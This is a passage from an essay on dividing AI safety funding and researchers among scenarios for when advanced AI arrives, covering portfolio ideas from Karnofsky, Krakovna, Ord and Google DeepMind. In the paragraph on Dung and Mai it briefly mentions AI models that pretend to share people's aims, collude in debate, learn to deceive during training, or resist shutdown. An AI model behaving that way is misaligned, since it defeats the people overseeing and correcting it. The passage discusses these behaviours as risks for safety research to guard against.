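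Karnofsky makes another argument that resembles the coin-tossing rule. Before they know which of them will become rich, donors with different priorities might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the rest will give some of it to the others' causes. By his figures, the rich donor would give up at most half of what she could have achieved for her own cause, and the others would gain far more. Many of AI safety's new donors became rich because AI advanced quickly. Under such an agreement, they would owe some of their money to work that would be useful if AI progress slowed.

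In a later update, Open Philanthropy considered treating worldviews as agents that could make deals with one another. For example, an early-AI fund and a late-AI fund could both benefit from a loan. The late fund would lend money now, and the early fund would repay it with interest in the 2030s if advanced AI has not arrived by then. If AI arrives early, the late fund would have no more use for the money anyway. The late fund should still keep enough money to begin work that takes many years, and it should ask for collateral, since a slowdown in AI might also ruin the donors who are supposed to repay the loan.

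Reserving a share for each scenario can leave every project with too little money. This would happen if a funder divided $20 million among ten scenarios, because some work achieves nothing below a certain size. A small fund should choose one scenario and support it properly. The problem is much smaller for Coefficient Giving, where a tenth of this year's AI commitments would be about $100 million, enough to staff several institutes. Karnofsky's rule of thumb was to invest in each cause until returns fell sharply or the money could clearly do more elsewhere, rather than to give every cause an equal share.

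### Cover assumptions that nobody else covers

A field can also bet too heavily on assumptions that have nothing to do with dates. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) proposed valuing a research project partly for relying on reasonable assumptions that other projects don't share. Some of this research would turn out to be useless, but it would be more likely that at least one project had the right assumptions.

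Krakovna compared research groups by their assumptions. Some expected future AI to resemble today's and so tested existing systems, while others tried to work out safety from first principles. Some wanted to define a concept such as "low impact" explicitly, while others preferred to have a system learn it from human feedback. Krakovna thought too few people were studying less popular learning methods, or general AI built from many separately trained parts. MIRI's research was controversial, but Krakovna considered it quite useful because no other group shared its combination of assumptions.

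A funder could apply this by asking each applicant to list the conditions under which the project would be worthless, and comparing the lists. That would add perhaps a page to each application. Krakovna also mentioned a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. Suppose 30 proposals pass, 24 for the early scenario and 6 for the late one, and there is money for 10. Reviewers who expect AI soon might choose 10 early projects, while a lottery would on average choose 8 early and 2 late. But a lottery would sometimes miss the best proposal, and it can't correct an imbalance among the applicants.

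Since 2017 the field has moved strongly towards some of these assumptions. Krakovna's example of learning from feedback was a system people had taught to do a backflip. By 2024, better use of human feedback was the largest topic in Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers. Most large teams now also study the kind of AI companies already sell.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's approach, including that developers will keep using the current methods of building AI and that abilities won't jump suddenly without a jump in computing power or research effort. It says that if progress under the current methods stalls, much of the planned research will lose its relevance, but there will also be much less danger. If a different method replaces them, the company will have to rethink its approach fundamentally. Other funders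 can use the list to find gaps, the most obvious being safety research for AI that works differently from today's.

Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques makes the portfolio idea more precise. Training a model on another AI's feedback and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision share the same six of the seven weaknesses they considered, so adding the second to the first would give little extra protection. Two other techniques complement each other much better. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. It may expose a model that only pretends to share people's aims, but it could fail if the debaters colluded. The other adjusts the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour. Collusion wouldn't affect it, but a model that had learned to deceive early in training might fool it. Their main shared weakness is that a model may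 learn the wrong lesson from its safety training.

It isn't yet clear whether debate works in practice, or whether developers can combine the two. The portfolio idea is still used, but mostly to choose techniques. Nobody seems to have applied it systematically to arrival dates.

An unusual assumption may also be unpopular because it is wrong, so a contrarian who looks only for neglected areas will find many that are neglected for good reason. Krakovna would presumably reply that she asked for reasonable assumptions, but people disagree about what is reasonable. For example, she valued MIRI's theoretical work, while Open Philanthropy declined to fund most research of that kind.

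Probabilities help determine how many teams should work on an unlikely assumption. Suppose forty teams rely on an assumption that is 30% likely to be true, and another assumption, equally important if true, is 1% likely. If returns are logarithmic, the unlikely one should get between one and two teams. A contrarian who starts the first team may therefore help the field, but starting a fifth would probably waste money. Before starting, she should ask people who have rejected the idea why they did, since they may have tried it.

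### Prefer work that lasts, and agree when to move

People could also reduce the need to choose by doing work that helps in several scenarios. In Delaney's grid, this work would score high in every column. Google DeepMind looks for something similar, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls an "anytime" approach, one that the company could put into place at any point. A monitoring system that works this year and improves every year would qualify, unlike a theory that is useless until complete.

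How much good an adaptable project must do to be worth choosing depends on how well the field has divided itself. At the best division of 300 and 100, a project that helps in both scenarios beats a specialised one if it does more than half as much good in each scenario as a project specialised for it. At 380 and 20, it would have to do at least 86% as much good in each to beat joining the late scenario. If everyone prefers adaptable work, that may become crowded too, leaving nobody to build a safety community in China.

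The field might leave some questions to future AI systems. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 forum post, discusses which ones people need to work on now. In reply, Ord proposed putting less effort into questions that AI may later take over. Under this rule, if there is a 50% chance that AI will later do enough work on a question to make today's work irrelevant, the field would put half as much effort into it as into an equally important question without that chance. If the chance is 90%, it would put in a tenth as much. The rule assumes that returns to effort are logarithmic and that AI will do either an overwhelming amount of work on the question or almost none.

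Ord doubts that the chance often exceeds 90%. People outside the AI companies may not have access to the best systems, AI may become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy, and new ideas need time to spread before anyone acts on them. The discount is also smaller than many differences between projects. If someone's best late-stage project is three times as good as her best alternative, she should still choose it when the chance is 50%, but not when it is 90%.

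Organisations could decide in advance when to move people between scenarios. Suppose the early scenario is three times as important as the late one, and a third of its importance comes from the chance that AI research is automated during 2027. If the year ends without that happening, the early scenario will be only twice as important. The best division of 400 people would then shift from 300 on the early scenario and 100 on the late one to 267 and 133, even if nobody has learned anything else. The 33 people who should move could volunteer now and start learning about their new subject. Boards could schedule a review for January 2028, and funders could write the date into their grants.

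People who move lose some of their expertise, and that loss can be large for established researchers. The move could also be badly timed. If automation comes in February 2028, the 33 will have left a month too soon. Moving about eight people a quarter would reduce that risk, and so would naming the evidence that should cancel the move or bring people back. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change, for example if AI systems begin to resist being shut down. A field could also keep in reserve a few people who know the late scenario well enough to train others.

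### One planner's mistakes

If a single organisation counted the people, chose the target and paid everyone to move, a mistake in its forecast would affect the whole field. Funding is already concentrated enough for this to be a real danger. Coefficient Giving says that it has no precise formula for balancing worldviews and that reasonable people would weigh the uncertainties differently.

Dividing the jobs would work better than leaving everyone to decide alone, because people who decide alone may still crowd onto one scenario if they all rely on the same forecast. An independent group could count how much effort goes to each scenario, several funders could each choose their own targets, and researchers could still decide for themselves what to work on. Central organisation can also protect variety. The RECOVERY trial, for example, tested rival drugs side by side.

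A funder that reserves money for scenarios where AI arrives late should let someone who expects late arrival decide how to spend it. A grantmaker who expects AI in 2028 will probably prefer projects that promise results by then, even when the money is meant for AI arriving in 2045. The funder could also publish how it plans to divide its money among scenarios, and why, so that donors who disagree know which scenarios to support.
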